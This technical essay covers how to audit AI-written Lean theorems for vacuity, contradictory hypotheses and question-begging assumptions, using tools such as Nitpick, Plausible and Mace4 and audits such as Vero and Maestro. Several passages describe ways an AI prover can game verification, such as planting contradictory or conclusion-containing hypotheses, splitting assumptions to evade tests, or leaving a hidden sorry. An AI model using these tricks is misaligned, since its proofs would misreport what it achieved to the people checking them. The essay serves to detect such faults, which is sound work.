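Hardware engineers had this problem long before AI provers existed. In model checking, a program explores the states a circuit can reach and checks whether a property holds. If the property is that every request eventually receives a reply, a circuit that never issues a request passes. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research lab in Haifa gave an efficient way to detect such vacuous passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes their estimate that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Their estimate is for hardware specifications, not AI-written theorems.

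*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, traces the idea's history. In 2003, Kupferman and Vardi called a pass vacuous if some part of the property has no effect on the result. In the example, we could replace "receives a reply" with anything and the circuit would still pass. Goal replacement applies the same test to a theorem's conclusion. Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but *Bounded Loops* notes that there is no equivalent for the commands and test suites that usually decide whether an AI agent has finished a task.

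Program verifiers, which prove that code meets its specification, have a version of the proof-of-False test. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes these "smoke tests", which are available in Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C. The tool inserts the line `assert false` at various points in a program and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the specification is inconsistent or the program can never reach that line. Certora's verifier has an option that does this for whole rules. According to Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, the verifier tries to prove each rule twice, the second time with a single `assert false` in place of the rule's own assertions. If the second attempt also succeeds, the first success is meaningless.

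A contradictory specification can look harmless, as in an example from Tomb and Joshi in the programming language Dafny. A search function has a specification but no code yet. The specification requires it to return a position strictly between two given positions where the list contains the number sought. The calling code searches the list [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no such position exists. Dafny still assumes that the function returns one, and then proves that the list contains 45 at that position. The specification can be met when the positions are further apart and the number is between them, so a contradiction may appear only where other code uses the assumption.

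Tomb and Joshi developed a method that avoids the repeated runs. They label each assumption and goal in a program, then have the solver report which labels its proof used. If the goal isn't among them, the proof was vacuous. The list also shows which assumptions were unnecessary. Solvers don't always return the shortest possible list, so it can include labels the proof didn't need. If the goal's label is one of these, a vacuous proof could go unnoticed. Tomb and Joshi had not seen this cause problems in practice.

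### Why a failed search proves nothing

If a test finds a contradiction, the result is certain because Lean has checked the proof. The hypotheses may still be contradictory when a test finds nothing, and better software can't rule this out in every case.

To see why, take any computer program P and consider the hypothesis that P never finishes running.

- If P does finish, then running it refutes the hypothesis, so `False` is provable.
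- If P never finishes, the hypothesis is true, and no contradiction follows from it (assuming that Lean's logic proves nothing false).

A method that could always tell whether a hypothesis is contradictory could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

A computer that worked through all possible proofs in order of length would eventually find a proof of `False` if one existed, but finding none after a year would not rule one out. Some methods always give an answer for restricted kinds of statement, such as those about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication of variables. However, most interesting theorems are not of these kinds.

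A failed search for a contradiction is stronger evidence of consistency when the prover is stronger and the search is longer. If `omega` and `simp` find no contradiction, that rules out little more than shallow ones. Thousands of failed attempts by a strong prover are better evidence, so a report should name the prover and give the number of attempts and the time limit. The only conclusive evidence of consistency is a model, such as n = 0 for variants C and D.

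### Theorems that are supposed to contain a contradiction

The main false alarm comes from theorems that something doesn't exist. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example, and one natural way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) (h : a^n + b^n = c^n) : False
```

When Fermat's Last Theorem is stated with hypotheses that describe a solution to Fermat's equation, those hypotheses are meant to contradict each other. Proving `False` from them proves the theorem, so the proof-of-False test can raise a false alarm. Goal replacement can too, because a proof that ends in a contradiction often works for any goal.

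A reviewer can deal with this by moving the denied condition into the conclusion, which here means deleting the hypothesis `h` and making the conclusion `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. The new theorem is equivalent to the old one because Lean defines "x ≠ y" as "x = y implies False". The remaining hypotheses, that a, b and c are positive and that n is at least 3, should be consistent, and they are, since a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 satisfies them.

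The rearrangement also exposes real faults. Suppose a prover added the hypotheses that n is even and that n is odd. This would be hard to notice in the original form, where the hypotheses are supposed to contradict each other. Once Fermat's equation is in the conclusion, the remaining hypotheses should be consistent, but these two still contradict each other.

An automatic checker can apply this rule whenever the conclusion is `False`, but it can't always tell which hypothesis to move. The hypothesis to move is the one that the source claim denies, which leaves the hypotheses that describe the situation to be tested.

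A valid proof can use vacuous lemmas, whose hypotheses can never all be true. The known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes that a solution exists, builds an elliptic curve from it, and shows that the curve would have impossible properties. Any lemma about that curve is vacuous because the solution doesn't exist. A vacuous lemma is harmless if the final theorem doesn't inherit its hypotheses, so it's best to run these tests on the final theorem. Smoke tests can also raise false alarms on unreachable code, where `assert false` is provable even if the specification is fine.

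### What audits have found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. These versions contain 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. One check used `omega` and `simp` to search for contradictions. Together, the checks produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings. For example, 1,518 concern a possible division by zero, which Lean permits and defines as 0.

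For 398 of the findings, the checks produced a certificate that the statement is faulty. Of these, 199 are the axiom findings in ProverBench and 79 are counterexamples. The remaining 120 or so include vacuous theorems, which the audit doesn't count separately. Contradictions shallow enough for `omega` and `simp` to find therefore seem to affect at most about 1% of the problems. The checks would probably miss deeper ones, like the contradiction about the Fresnel zeros.

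Contradictory hypotheses make a benchmark easier, while some other faults make it harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took the 20 unprovable problems on which DeepSeek's small model and Kimina-Prover had both scored zero, corrected the statements and ran the provers again. DeepSeek's model then solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the original faults had mostly made the problems easier, and repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, the effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

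Mei and Douglas ran their vacuity check on three collections of Lean statements that other researchers had published. It flagged 39 statements, and experts judged 21 of those alarms false. Besides replacing the goal, the check flags any theorem that a trivial method such as `simp` can prove, and some good theorems are that easy. Goal replacement could not have caused 13 of the 21 false alarms, because they came from two collections that contained no proofs for it to run on.

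They also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements. Their language-model review flagged all 20, but the vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs in which to replace the goal. A pipeline that relies on goal replacement alone will therefore miss contradictions until a prover has exploited them, which is too late if the aim is to keep bad statements out of training.

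In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on theorems about games. Their AI system plays an unfamiliar puzzle game, works out its rules, writes them in Lean, and proves whether a level can be won. A theorem that no sequence of moves wins is a nonexistence theorem, so assuming a winning sequence should lead to a contradiction. But the theorem is vacuous if its other premises can't all be satisfied or if it allows no starting position.

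To see what their checks could detect, Pan and colleagues planted errors in three of these game models. Their audit of theorem statements flagged all six vacuous theorems. Neither the audit nor Lean detected any of the 18 wrong game rules, or any of the six theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model. Six vacuous theorems is a small sample, and the researchers planted the errors themselves. The failure to detect wrong rules is more informative because we should expect it. A wrong rule usually describes a consistent game that differs from the one the system is playing.

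The same thing happened without any planted errors. In one run, the system had not discovered that a block collects fuel by growing onto it. Lean accepted its proof that winning the level takes at least 20 units. The proof was valid under the rules the system had written, but the real game can be won with 19. Pan and colleagues told the system only that a win with fewer units existed. It went back to playing, found the missing rule and proved the correct minimum.

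## Searching for models and counterexamples

A failed attempt to derive `False` never proves that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, but a single case that satisfies all of them does. A single case can also prove that a statement is false. These are two different searches:

- A model of the hypotheses proves that the theorem is not vacuous.
- A countermodel to the target statement is a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. It proves that the statement is false, so no honest proof of it exists.

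In the running example, each takes a line or two of Lean:

```lean
-- models of the hypotheses of C and D
example : ∃ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n < 40 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩

-- a countermodel to the original claim
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  fun h => absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

| Statement | Model of the hypotheses | Countermodel |
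|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Any n, since there are no hypotheses | n = 40 |
| Variant A, with its axiom as a hypothesis | None | None |
| Variant B | None | None |
| Variant C | n = 0 | None |
| Variant D | n = 0 | None |

The last column is empty for all four variants because Lean has accepted them, and a proved theorem has no countermodel. Once a proof exists, only the search for a model can reveal a fault. Before that, it makes sense to search for a countermodel first, because finding one shows both that the hypotheses are consistent and that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

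A tool that finds counterexamples can also find models, because if a theorem's conclusion is replaced with `False`, any case that satisfies the hypotheses is a counterexample. The reviewer can give this altered theorem to both a prover and a counterexample finder, and whichever succeeds settles whether the hypotheses are consistent. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), which uses Isabelle to formalize legal arguments, describes running a prover, a model search and a countermodel search in parallel on each candidate theorem.

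### How Nitpick finds a counterexample

Isabelle's main tool for this is Nitpick. Blanchette (2025), in *Picking Nits*, the tool's user guide, works through an example about functions. Suppose f maps a set B into a set A, and some function g undoes it, so that g(f(x)) = x for every x in B. Must f reach every element of A? Slightly simplified, Nitpick answers as follows:

1. It turns the claim around and looks for a case where g undoes f but f misses some element of A.
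2. It gives the missed element a name, y. The task is now to find f, g and y such that g(f(x)) = x and f(x) ≠ y for every x in B.
3. It picks finite sizes for the sets, by default from 1 to 10. If both sets have one element, f misses nothing. Now let B = {b₁} and A = {a₁, a₂}.
4. Kodkod, a library from MIT, translates the problem into true-or-false variables. One variable stands for "f(b₁) = a₁", another for "f(b₁) = a₂", and two more for "y = a₁" and "y = a₂". The function g needs none, because b₁ is its only possible value. The conditions are that exactly one variable in each pair is true, and that f(b₁) and y are different.
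5. A SAT solver, which is a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying such conditions, makes "f(b₁) = a₁" and "y = a₂" true.
6. Nitpick translates the solution back and reports that f sends b₁ to a₁, g sends both a₁ and a₂ to b₁, and f misses a₂.

To check whether a set of axioms is consistent, the user states `False` as a lemma and runs Nitpick on it. Any model of the axioms is a counterexample to `False`, and Nitpick prints it if it finds one. This is usually fast. In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), a study of the logic of obligation, Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds on a laptop chip, all of them correct.

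Numbers are harder because there are infinitely many. Nitpick keeps a finite set of them and treats every other number as undefined, so a formula can be true, false or unknown. In its simpler encoding, a size of 10 means the numbers 0 to 9. For problems with multiplication, it tends to use a binary encoding, with at most 10 bits by default. The largest number that fits is 1023, but refuting the original claim at n = 40 involves 1681, which needs 11 bits. Nitpick would miss this counterexample with the default settings.

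The third truth value causes a more basic problem. Take the hypothesis that n + 1 ≠ n for every natural number n. It is true, but Nitpick can check it only for the numbers it has kept, so the hypothesis stays unknown however many numbers the user allows. Nitpick marks any counterexample that depends on such a value:

| What Nitpick reports | What it means |
|---|---|
| A counterexample | The values refute the statement |
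| A "quasi genuine" counterexample | The values refute the statement unless they violate an axiom that Nitpick left out, or the user misused a risky option |
| A "potentially spurious" counterexample | Nitpick could not evaluate part of the statement, so somebody has to check the values |
| No counterexample | Nitpick found none within the sizes it tried |

The last of these can be badly misleading. Blanchette's example is the plainly false claim that the successor function, which adds 1 to a number, has every property. Nitpick finds no counterexample because in any finite set of numbers, the successor of the largest lies outside the set. The function is therefore not fully defined, and the truth of any statement about it as a whole is unknown.

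### Testing random values

A simpler method is to treat the statement as a program and run it on many inputs. Isabelle's Quickcheck can draw these inputs at random, try all small inputs in order, or start with partly unspecified inputs and fill in details only when the calculation needs them.

Lean's tool for random testing is Plausible, and Mathlib users can call it as a tactic:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
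  plausible
```

Plausible draws values of n, starting small and moving to larger ones, and checks the statement for each. If a value refutes the statement, Plausible looks for a smaller one and prints the result. Random testing suits this claim because the claim is false for 14 of the 100 numbers from 0 to 99. A tester that drew 100 numbers uniformly at random from that range would miss all 14 about once in 3.5 million runs, but one that drew only numbers below 40 would never find a counterexample.

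If Plausible finds no counterexample, it closes the goal with a `sorry`. An axiom audit will show this, but a pipeline that only checks for error messages could count the theorem as proved.

Random testing can fail when a theorem has hypotheses, because a draw is useful only if it satisfies all of them. For example, a random list of ten different numbers is in increasing order once in 3,628,800 draws on average. If the theorem is about sorted lists, Plausible would discard almost every list and eventually give up. It would also give up on variant B, where no number can satisfy the hypotheses, so the reviewer can't tell from this result whether the hypotheses are contradictory or just rarely true. Generating suitable cases directly helps, for instance by sorting each random list before using it.

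Quickcheck and Nitpick suit different problems, and Cruanes and Blanchette (2016), in *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory*, recommend using both. In their experience, Nitpick was better for debugging the axioms of the C++ memory model, where the difficulty was the number of combinations. For a formalization of a Java-like language, writing an executable specification and testing it with Quickcheck made more sense. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of Isabelle, also describes Nitpick as better for set theory, logic and finite combinatorics.

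### Finite model finders and the difficulty with Lean

Some model finders work outside any proof assistant. Mace4, which William McCune wrote as a companion to the prover Prover9, takes axioms in first-order logic and searches for a finite structure that satisfies them. Given the group axioms and the condition that ab ≠ ba for some a and b, it searches for a multiplication table that satisfies both. The smallest one has six elements. It is a model of the group axioms and a counterexample to the claim that all groups are commutative. Early versions of Mace used a SAT solver, but Mace4 fills in the table directly.

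Some consistent assumptions have no finite model at all. Suppose a prover assumes the following about an ordering:

1. Nothing comes before itself.
2. If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
3. Every element comes before some other element.

The natural numbers in their usual order satisfy all three. In a finite structure, however, a sequence in which each element is later than the one before must eventually repeat an element. By line 2, the repeated element comes before itself, which contradicts line 1. Mace4 would therefore find no model at any size, just as it would for contradictory assumptions. To prove that these assumptions are consistent, a person or an AI prover has to describe an infinite model and prove in Lean that it satisfies them.

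Most of these tools also can't read Lean's statements directly. Lean uses dependent types, types that mention values, such as the type of lists of length n. Cruanes and Blanchette designed Nunchaku, a successor to Nitpick, to work with several proof assistants. It translates a statement in stages into a form an existing solver can handle, then translates any model back. For dependent types, they proposed dropping the value from the type and adding it back as a condition, so that "a list of length n" becomes "a list, provided its length is n". Nunchaku can also handle well-behaved recursive definitions over infinite types. But for arbitrary hypotheses about infinitely many objects, Cruanes and Blanchette call the situation "hopeless".

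Le Hénaff (2018), in *Meta-programming with the Lean proof assistant*, built a prototype that connected Nunchaku to Lean 3. It found the counterexample n = 1 to the claim that n + n = 3n for every natural number n. It failed on problems that needed dependent types, including statements about groups in general, because Lean defines a group as a record whose later fields refer to earlier ones. The Coq plugin seems to have failed too, since Inria labels it "not-working" on Nunchaku's project page. A newer tool, Chako, connects Nunchaku to current Lean, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues still describe dependent types as a challenge for model finders. For Lean projects, the practical options are Plausible for statements that Lean can evaluate and an AI prover for the rest, with Lean checking that the prover's proposed case satisfies the hypotheses.

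### Gödel's ontological argument

The best-known success for these tools involves a short formal proof that God exists, which the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down around 1970 and philosophers discussed for decades. In 2013 the automated prover LEO-II found that Gödel's original axioms contradict each other. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explain the contradiction in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016). Turning LEO-II's output into an argument that people could follow took them considerable work.

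Gödel's axioms concern "positive" properties, and a God-like being has all of them. The contradiction involves two definitions. A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property x has, and x has necessary existence if each essence of x necessarily belongs to something. Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive, and they imply that any positive property could belong to something.

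1. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing has it, so it vacuously implies every other property.
2. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
3. Necessary existence is positive, so there is a possible situation in which some x has it.
4. In that situation, there must be something with each essence of x, including something that is different from itself. This is impossible.

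Dana Scott's version of the argument, which most later writers used, adds that a property can be an essence of x only if x has it. This blocks line 2. Nitpick found a model of Scott's axioms, which shows that they are consistent. A model needs only one possible world containing one being, if a property counts as positive exactly when that being has it.

The two versions differ by a single condition in a definition, and readers missed the consequence for about 40 years. Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true, an objection the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel raised in the 1980s.

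### Requiring a witness before an assumption

A system can require the user to supply a model before it accepts an assumption, so that nobody has to search for one afterwards. ACL2, a prover used mainly for hardware and software, does this with a command called `encapsulate`. For example, a user might want to reason about an unspecified function f whose values are always prime. The user must first give a specific function with this property, called a witness, and ACL2 must prove that it has the property. The function that always returns 2 works. ACL2 then hides the witness, so later proofs can use only the fact that f(n) is always prime. If the user also required that f(n) = n² + n + 41, no witness would exist and ACL2 would reject the assumption. ACL2 also has a separate command that adds axioms without a witness, so a reviewer should check that the AI prover hasn't used it.

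Lean users can follow the same practice by collecting assumptions in a structure and building an example of it:

```lean
structure PrimeSource where
  f : ℕ → ℕ
  f_prime : ∀ n, Nat.Prime (f n)

def witness : PrimeSource where
  f := fun _ => 2
  f_prime := fun _ => Nat.prime_two
```

Lean accepts `witness` only if it includes a proof of every condition in the structure. The definition therefore proves that theorems about an arbitrary `PrimeSource` apply to at least one object. Lean doesn't require such an example before a theorem uses the structure, so a project or pipeline has to require it. Type classes work the same way, with an instance as the witness.

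A simple witness such as the constant function 2 rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for the function a user cares about. Similarly, a network with no connections might satisfy every hypothesis of a theorem about large networks even if no realistic network does. It's therefore better to ask for a witness from the intended application as well.

### Vero's audit of specifications

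In software verification, a specification states what a program must do. If no program can meet it, an AI agent that fails the task has done nothing wrong, and any theorem that assumes a program meets it is vacuous. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, deal with this in a benchmark of 43 software projects and 2,705 specifications in Lean. The agent writes code and proves that it meets the specifications. Alternatively, it can submit a proof that something is wrong with the task. Vero accepts three kinds:

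- The benchmark's own reference code fails at least one specification.
- No possible code meets a particular specification.
- Each specification in a group can be met alone, but no code meets them all.

For the last kind, the agent has to supply code that meets each specification separately, and a proof that no code meets all of them at once. This shows that the fault is in the combination.

One such conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text. One specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it by checking that the character's code lay within the forbidden range. Excluding "=" from that range fixed the conflict.

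While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, and six groups of specifications that no code could meet. They checked each case by hand against the original software. Of the 38 faults, 18 were mistranslations and 17 came from a missing condition. For instance, three specifications for a key-value store allowed any method of comparing keys, and GPT-5.5 refuted them with a method that gives the same answer for every pair. Ye and colleagues then required the comparison to report "equal" exactly when the keys are equal.

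Repairs to a specification can also be wrong. Seven specifications for a library of bit sequences failed in certain cases, some because two sequences could have different lengths and others because a count could become too large for a 64-bit number. The first proposed fix for the counting problem was still false for long enough sequences, and a second AI auditor caught the error. After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved in Lean that the reference code meets all seven specifications, which is much stronger evidence than another failed search for a counterexample.

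Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. The overlap suggests a second auditor is useful but finds few new faults. Ye and colleagues still reviewed every specification by hand, because a specification that can be met may not be the intended one.

### Maestro's verified countermodels

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) uses similar evidence while a proof is under way. The system divides a theorem among several AI workers, and a coordinator revises the plan when one gets stuck. The workers can't change the theorem's definitions or hypotheses. A worker can report that the theorem seems false, but the system doesn't accept this claim without a proof. It tries to prove the theorem's negation and, in parallel, to build a countermodel that satisfies every hypothesis. Either must compile in Lean with the original definitions and hypotheses unchanged.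 If neither does, the system reports the claim as unverified.

A proof of the negation shows nothing if the frozen axioms contradict each other. Maestro therefore instructs the AI judge that reviews such claims to look for proofs that rely on contradictory axioms. A countermodel is safer, as long as the proofs about it don't use the frozen axioms, because contradictory axioms have no model.

Sometimes only a countermodel can show that a theorem has no proof. One task was to prove that an array's length minus 1 is never below the smallest number a computer can store in 32 bits. The translated library left out the fact that an array's length can't be negative, so the theorem couldn't be proved. Its negation couldn't be proved either, because nothing in the library implied that any array had a negative length. A countermodel can show that the theorem is unprovable by interpreting "length" in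 a way that satisfies everything in the library but makes the theorem false.

Maestro refuted 22 targets across ten benchmarks, most of which were false because of translation errors. One Putnam problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, but the Lean version had `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. In another case, the source paper was wrong too. According to its theorem, a certain kind of network with enough connections contains k of them packed closely together, but nothing guaranteed that the network had k connections in total. The Fano plane, a configuration of seven points and seven lines, satisfies every hypothesis for k = 8 but has only seven connections. The benchmark's maintainers later removed that problem.

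These refutations also make the scores easier to interpret. Lean-IMO-Bench has 60 olympiad-style problems. With three of the four models Li and colleagues tried, Maestro proved 59 of the problems and refuted the remaining one. Without the refutation, that problem would have looked too hard rather than false.

When Maestro writes the code as well as the proof, it uses counterexamples to repair the code. In one task, Claude Opus 5 wrote the textbook version of an algorithm for finding the largest possible flow through a network. The code passed every test. During the proof, a worker found that the code violated its specification on a network in which the same connection appeared twice. The coordinator sent this network to the worker responsible for the code, and Maestro then proved the corrected version.

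## Finding assumptions that already contain the conclusion

Variant C assumes its own conclusion, that n² + n + 41 is prime. It still passes the axiom audit and the contradiction tests, and its hypothesis has a model. Comparator rejects it if someone has written a target statement. Otherwise, a reviewer has to judge whether the hypothesis leaves anything to prove, which is harder than looking for a contradiction because no proof or model can settle the question.

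### Why the judgement needs a baseline

The fault in variant C can't be that its premises imply its conclusion, because that is true of every valid proof. Smith (2008), in *Why is question-begging considered a fallacy*, separates deductive fallacies, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, from fallacies in a broader sense, which are flaws that stop an argument from rationally supporting its conclusion. Begging the question is a fallacy only in the broader sense, and a kernel can detect only deductive fallacies.

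Rushby's *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument* quotes a dictionary definition of "beg" in this sense: "to take for granted without warrant". In a formal proof, the warrant for an assumption can come from the source claim, which may grant it, or from what is already known, meaning the library and any published results the reader accepts. The verdict on a Lean file depends on this combined baseline. Variant D, for example, is a faithful proof of a claim about numbers below 40 but a poor proof of a claim about all numbers. Similarly, a proof that assumed Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 would have assumed an open problem, while the same proof today could cite the theorem.

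Rushby, in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, proposes three related criteria for when a premise of a formal proof begs the question, and applies them to several formalizations of Anselm's medieval argument that God exists. Every formalization meets at least one criterion. Readers will disagree about whether this defeats the argument, because that depends on whether they already had independent grounds for the premise.

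### Checking each assumption against the source

Five tests help with the judgement, and a reviewer can run them in the order shown.

| Test | Variant C | Variant D | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every assumption against the source | The source doesn't grant the hypothesis | The source doesn't grant n < 40 | An assumption that matches a source sentence in wording but not in meaning |
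| Prove the goal from the assumption in one line | Succeeds | Fails, if the line may only cite the assumption | A reworded assumption, or one split into two |
| Remove the assumption | The proof breaks | The proof breaks | The difference between honest and question-begging assumptions, since removing either usually breaks the proof |
| Prove the assumption equivalent to the conclusion | Succeeds | Fails at n = 42 | An assumption stronger than the conclusion |
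| Unfold structures and definitions | Nothing new, since the hypothesis is in plain sight | Nothing new | A condition deep in a long chain of definitions |

The list needs a rule for what counts as support. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) gives a workable rule. Each hypothesis must correspond to a quotation from the source, a prerequisite that the source implies, or something required to express the statement in Lean. The only implied prerequisites in its five main theorems are finite second moments, without which a variance or covariance would not exist.

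This comparison has caught hidden assumptions in a real project. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, describes how its author asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize almost the whole paper. The model worked for eight days, and on the second day the formalization revealed gaps in the paper's arguments that several AI reviews had missed. The author later compared the finished Lean code with the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that didn't follow from the paper's own. Further work removed those hypotheses.

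Quoting the source beside each hypothesis isn't enough unless someone also checks that the two mean the same thing. In the Olympic medals puzzle, DeepSeek-R1's premise corresponded to a sentence in the source, but the translation had made it identical to the conclusion.

### One-line proofs and split assumptions

The next test tries to close the goal using only the suspect assumption. For variant C, the tactic `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis that matches the goal, is enough:

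```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  assumption
```

The same tactic fails on variant D. Variant D's proof also fits on one line, but that line checks forty numbers for primality, so the length of a proof is a poor measure of the work in it. The test should allow only tactics that cite or rearrange the assumption. A strong prover closing the goal in a second is weaker evidence that the assumption contains the conclusion, because the step may still be real mathematics.

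Rewording the assumption defeats `assumption`. If the hypothesis is that n(n + 1) + 41 is prime, the reviewer has to supply a line of algebra:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime (n * (n + 1) + 41)) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  have e : n^2 + n + 41 = n * (n + 1) + 41 := by ring
  rwa [e]
```

A prover can also split the conclusion into two assumptions that each look harmless:

```lean
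theorem claim_split (Good : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ)
    (h₁ : Good n)
    (h₂ : ∀ m, Good m → Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41)) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := h₂ n h₁
```

The two hypotheses are that n is good and that m² + m + 41 is prime for every good m. Neither implies the conclusion alone, so testing them separately finds nothing. They are also consistent, since both hold if n = 0 and "good" means "below 40". But a property `Good` that satisfies both exists exactly when n² + n + 41 is prime, so together they assume the conclusion.

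The remedy is to test all the unsupported assumptions together. If any combination of them closes the goal, the full set does too, so the reviewer doesn't have to test each combination separately (ten assumptions have 1,023). If the full set closes the goal, the reviewer can then drop assumptions one at a time to find out which ones the proof needs. The tactic `solve_by_elim` is useful here because it applies hypotheses to one another.

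Replacing the central concept throughout the theorem is another way to catch a split assumption. Suppose the reviewer replaces `Nat.Prime` with an arbitrary property P:

```lean
example (P Good : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Good n)
    (h₂ : ∀ m, Good m → P (m^2 + m + 41)) :
    P (n^2 + n + 41) := h₂ n h₁
```

The proof still compiles, so it used no facts about primes beyond those in the hypotheses. Variant C's proof also compiles after this change, but variant D's does not. Goal replacement doesn't flag variant C because it changes only the conclusion. Rushby found a similar weakness in the formalizations of Anselm's argument. Each one entails a version that gives no meaning to the phrase "than which there is no greater". This leaves it open to the objection, raised by Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo, that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

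Some legitimate theorems are purely logical, so a proof that still passes the checker after the replacement isn't always faulty. But a proof meant to settle a hard question about primes should use some fact about primes.

### Removing the assumption

The reviewer can also delete the assumption and recompile. Variant C's proof breaks because the hypothesis was the whole proof, and variant D's breaks because `interval_cases` needs an upper bound on n. Removing a legitimate hypothesis usually breaks the proof too, so a break shows only that this proof needs the assumption. A prover may find another proof that doesn't need it, as happened with the extra hypotheses in the algebra paper. For an open conjecture, a prover's failure to find such a proof is only weak evidence that none exists.

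If a proof still checks after you remove an assumption, it didn't need that assumption. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026), a study of the pricing rules behind automated cryptocurrency exchanges, describes using Lean this way. An early version assumed, roughly, that prices don't depend on the path of trades. The formalization showed that the main result didn't need this assumption, and the final paper leaves it out.

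An unnecessary hypothesis may still belong in the statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* gives the example of a formula for the gamma function, Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs). The reference work excludes whole-number values of s, where the formula is undefined. Lean can prove the formula without this condition because it sets otherwise undefined expressions such as π/0 to 0, which makes both sides 0 at whole numbers. Mei and Douglas keep the condition to match the reference work.

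### Testing for equivalence

If the assumption and the conclusion are equivalent and the proof of this is short, the theorem has merely restated its assumption. Variant C's hypothesis and conclusion are identical. Variant D's are not equivalent, because n = 42 gives the prime 1847:

```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) ∧ ¬ n < 40 :=
  ⟨42, by norm_num⟩
```

A prover can easily evade a test for whether its assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. If it has to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime, it can assume both that this is true and that n is even. The combined assumption still contains the whole conclusion, but the test misses it because the assumption is stronger than the conclusion and so not equivalent to it.

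The test can also give false positives. If a library proves two statements, each implies the other given that library, even if they are unrelated. For example, "2 is prime" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem given a library that proves both. The reviewer therefore has to check how much mathematics the proof of equivalence contains.

An assumption begs the question when nearly all the work of getting from the baseline to the conclusion is in proving the assumption, and little is in deriving the conclusion from it. This division of work matters more than whether the assumption and the conclusion are equivalent. There is no agreed unit for the work, but the time and number of attempts a prover needs for each step give a rough comparison.

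### Unfolding structures and definitions

All of these tests need the assumption in view. A structure can hide variant C's hypothesis as easily as it hid variant D's bound:

```lean
structure EulerIndex where
  val : ℕ
  regular : Nat.Prime (val^2 + val + 41)

theorem claim_C' (n : EulerIndex) :
    Nat.Prime (n.val^2 + n.val + 41) := n.regular
```

The command `#print EulerIndex` lists the fields. The reviewer can then rewrite each condition as an ordinary hypothesis and run the other tests on it. If a field refers to another definition, the reviewer has to unfold that definition too.

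*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, defines the material to audit as the "statement closure". This consists of the theorem's full statement and every definition, notation and automatic conversion the statement relies on, except those from trusted libraries. Lemmas with complete proofs don't need this audit, because even a very odd lemma can't make a faithful theorem false once the kernel has checked everything. Skipping them greatly reduces the reading in a project with thousands of AI-written lemmas. It helps less when the statement itself depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

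### Honest conditional theorems

An unproved assumption is acceptable if the author discloses it. In 1986, Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a then-unproved conjecture about elliptic curves. Mathematicians understood that this did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it was a major advance because deriving the theorem from the conjecture was hard.

Whether a Lean theorem is conditional or has a hidden assumption therefore depends on what somebody claims about the code. Mickus and Petkevičius make a similar distinction. If a paper proves a bound for convex functions, a Lean theorem that assumes convexity can earn full credit. If the Lean theorem silently assumes strong convexity instead, it proves less than the paper claims and earns no credit.

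Announcing an assumption doesn't make a theorem worth having, though. Variant C is worthless however accurately its author describes it.

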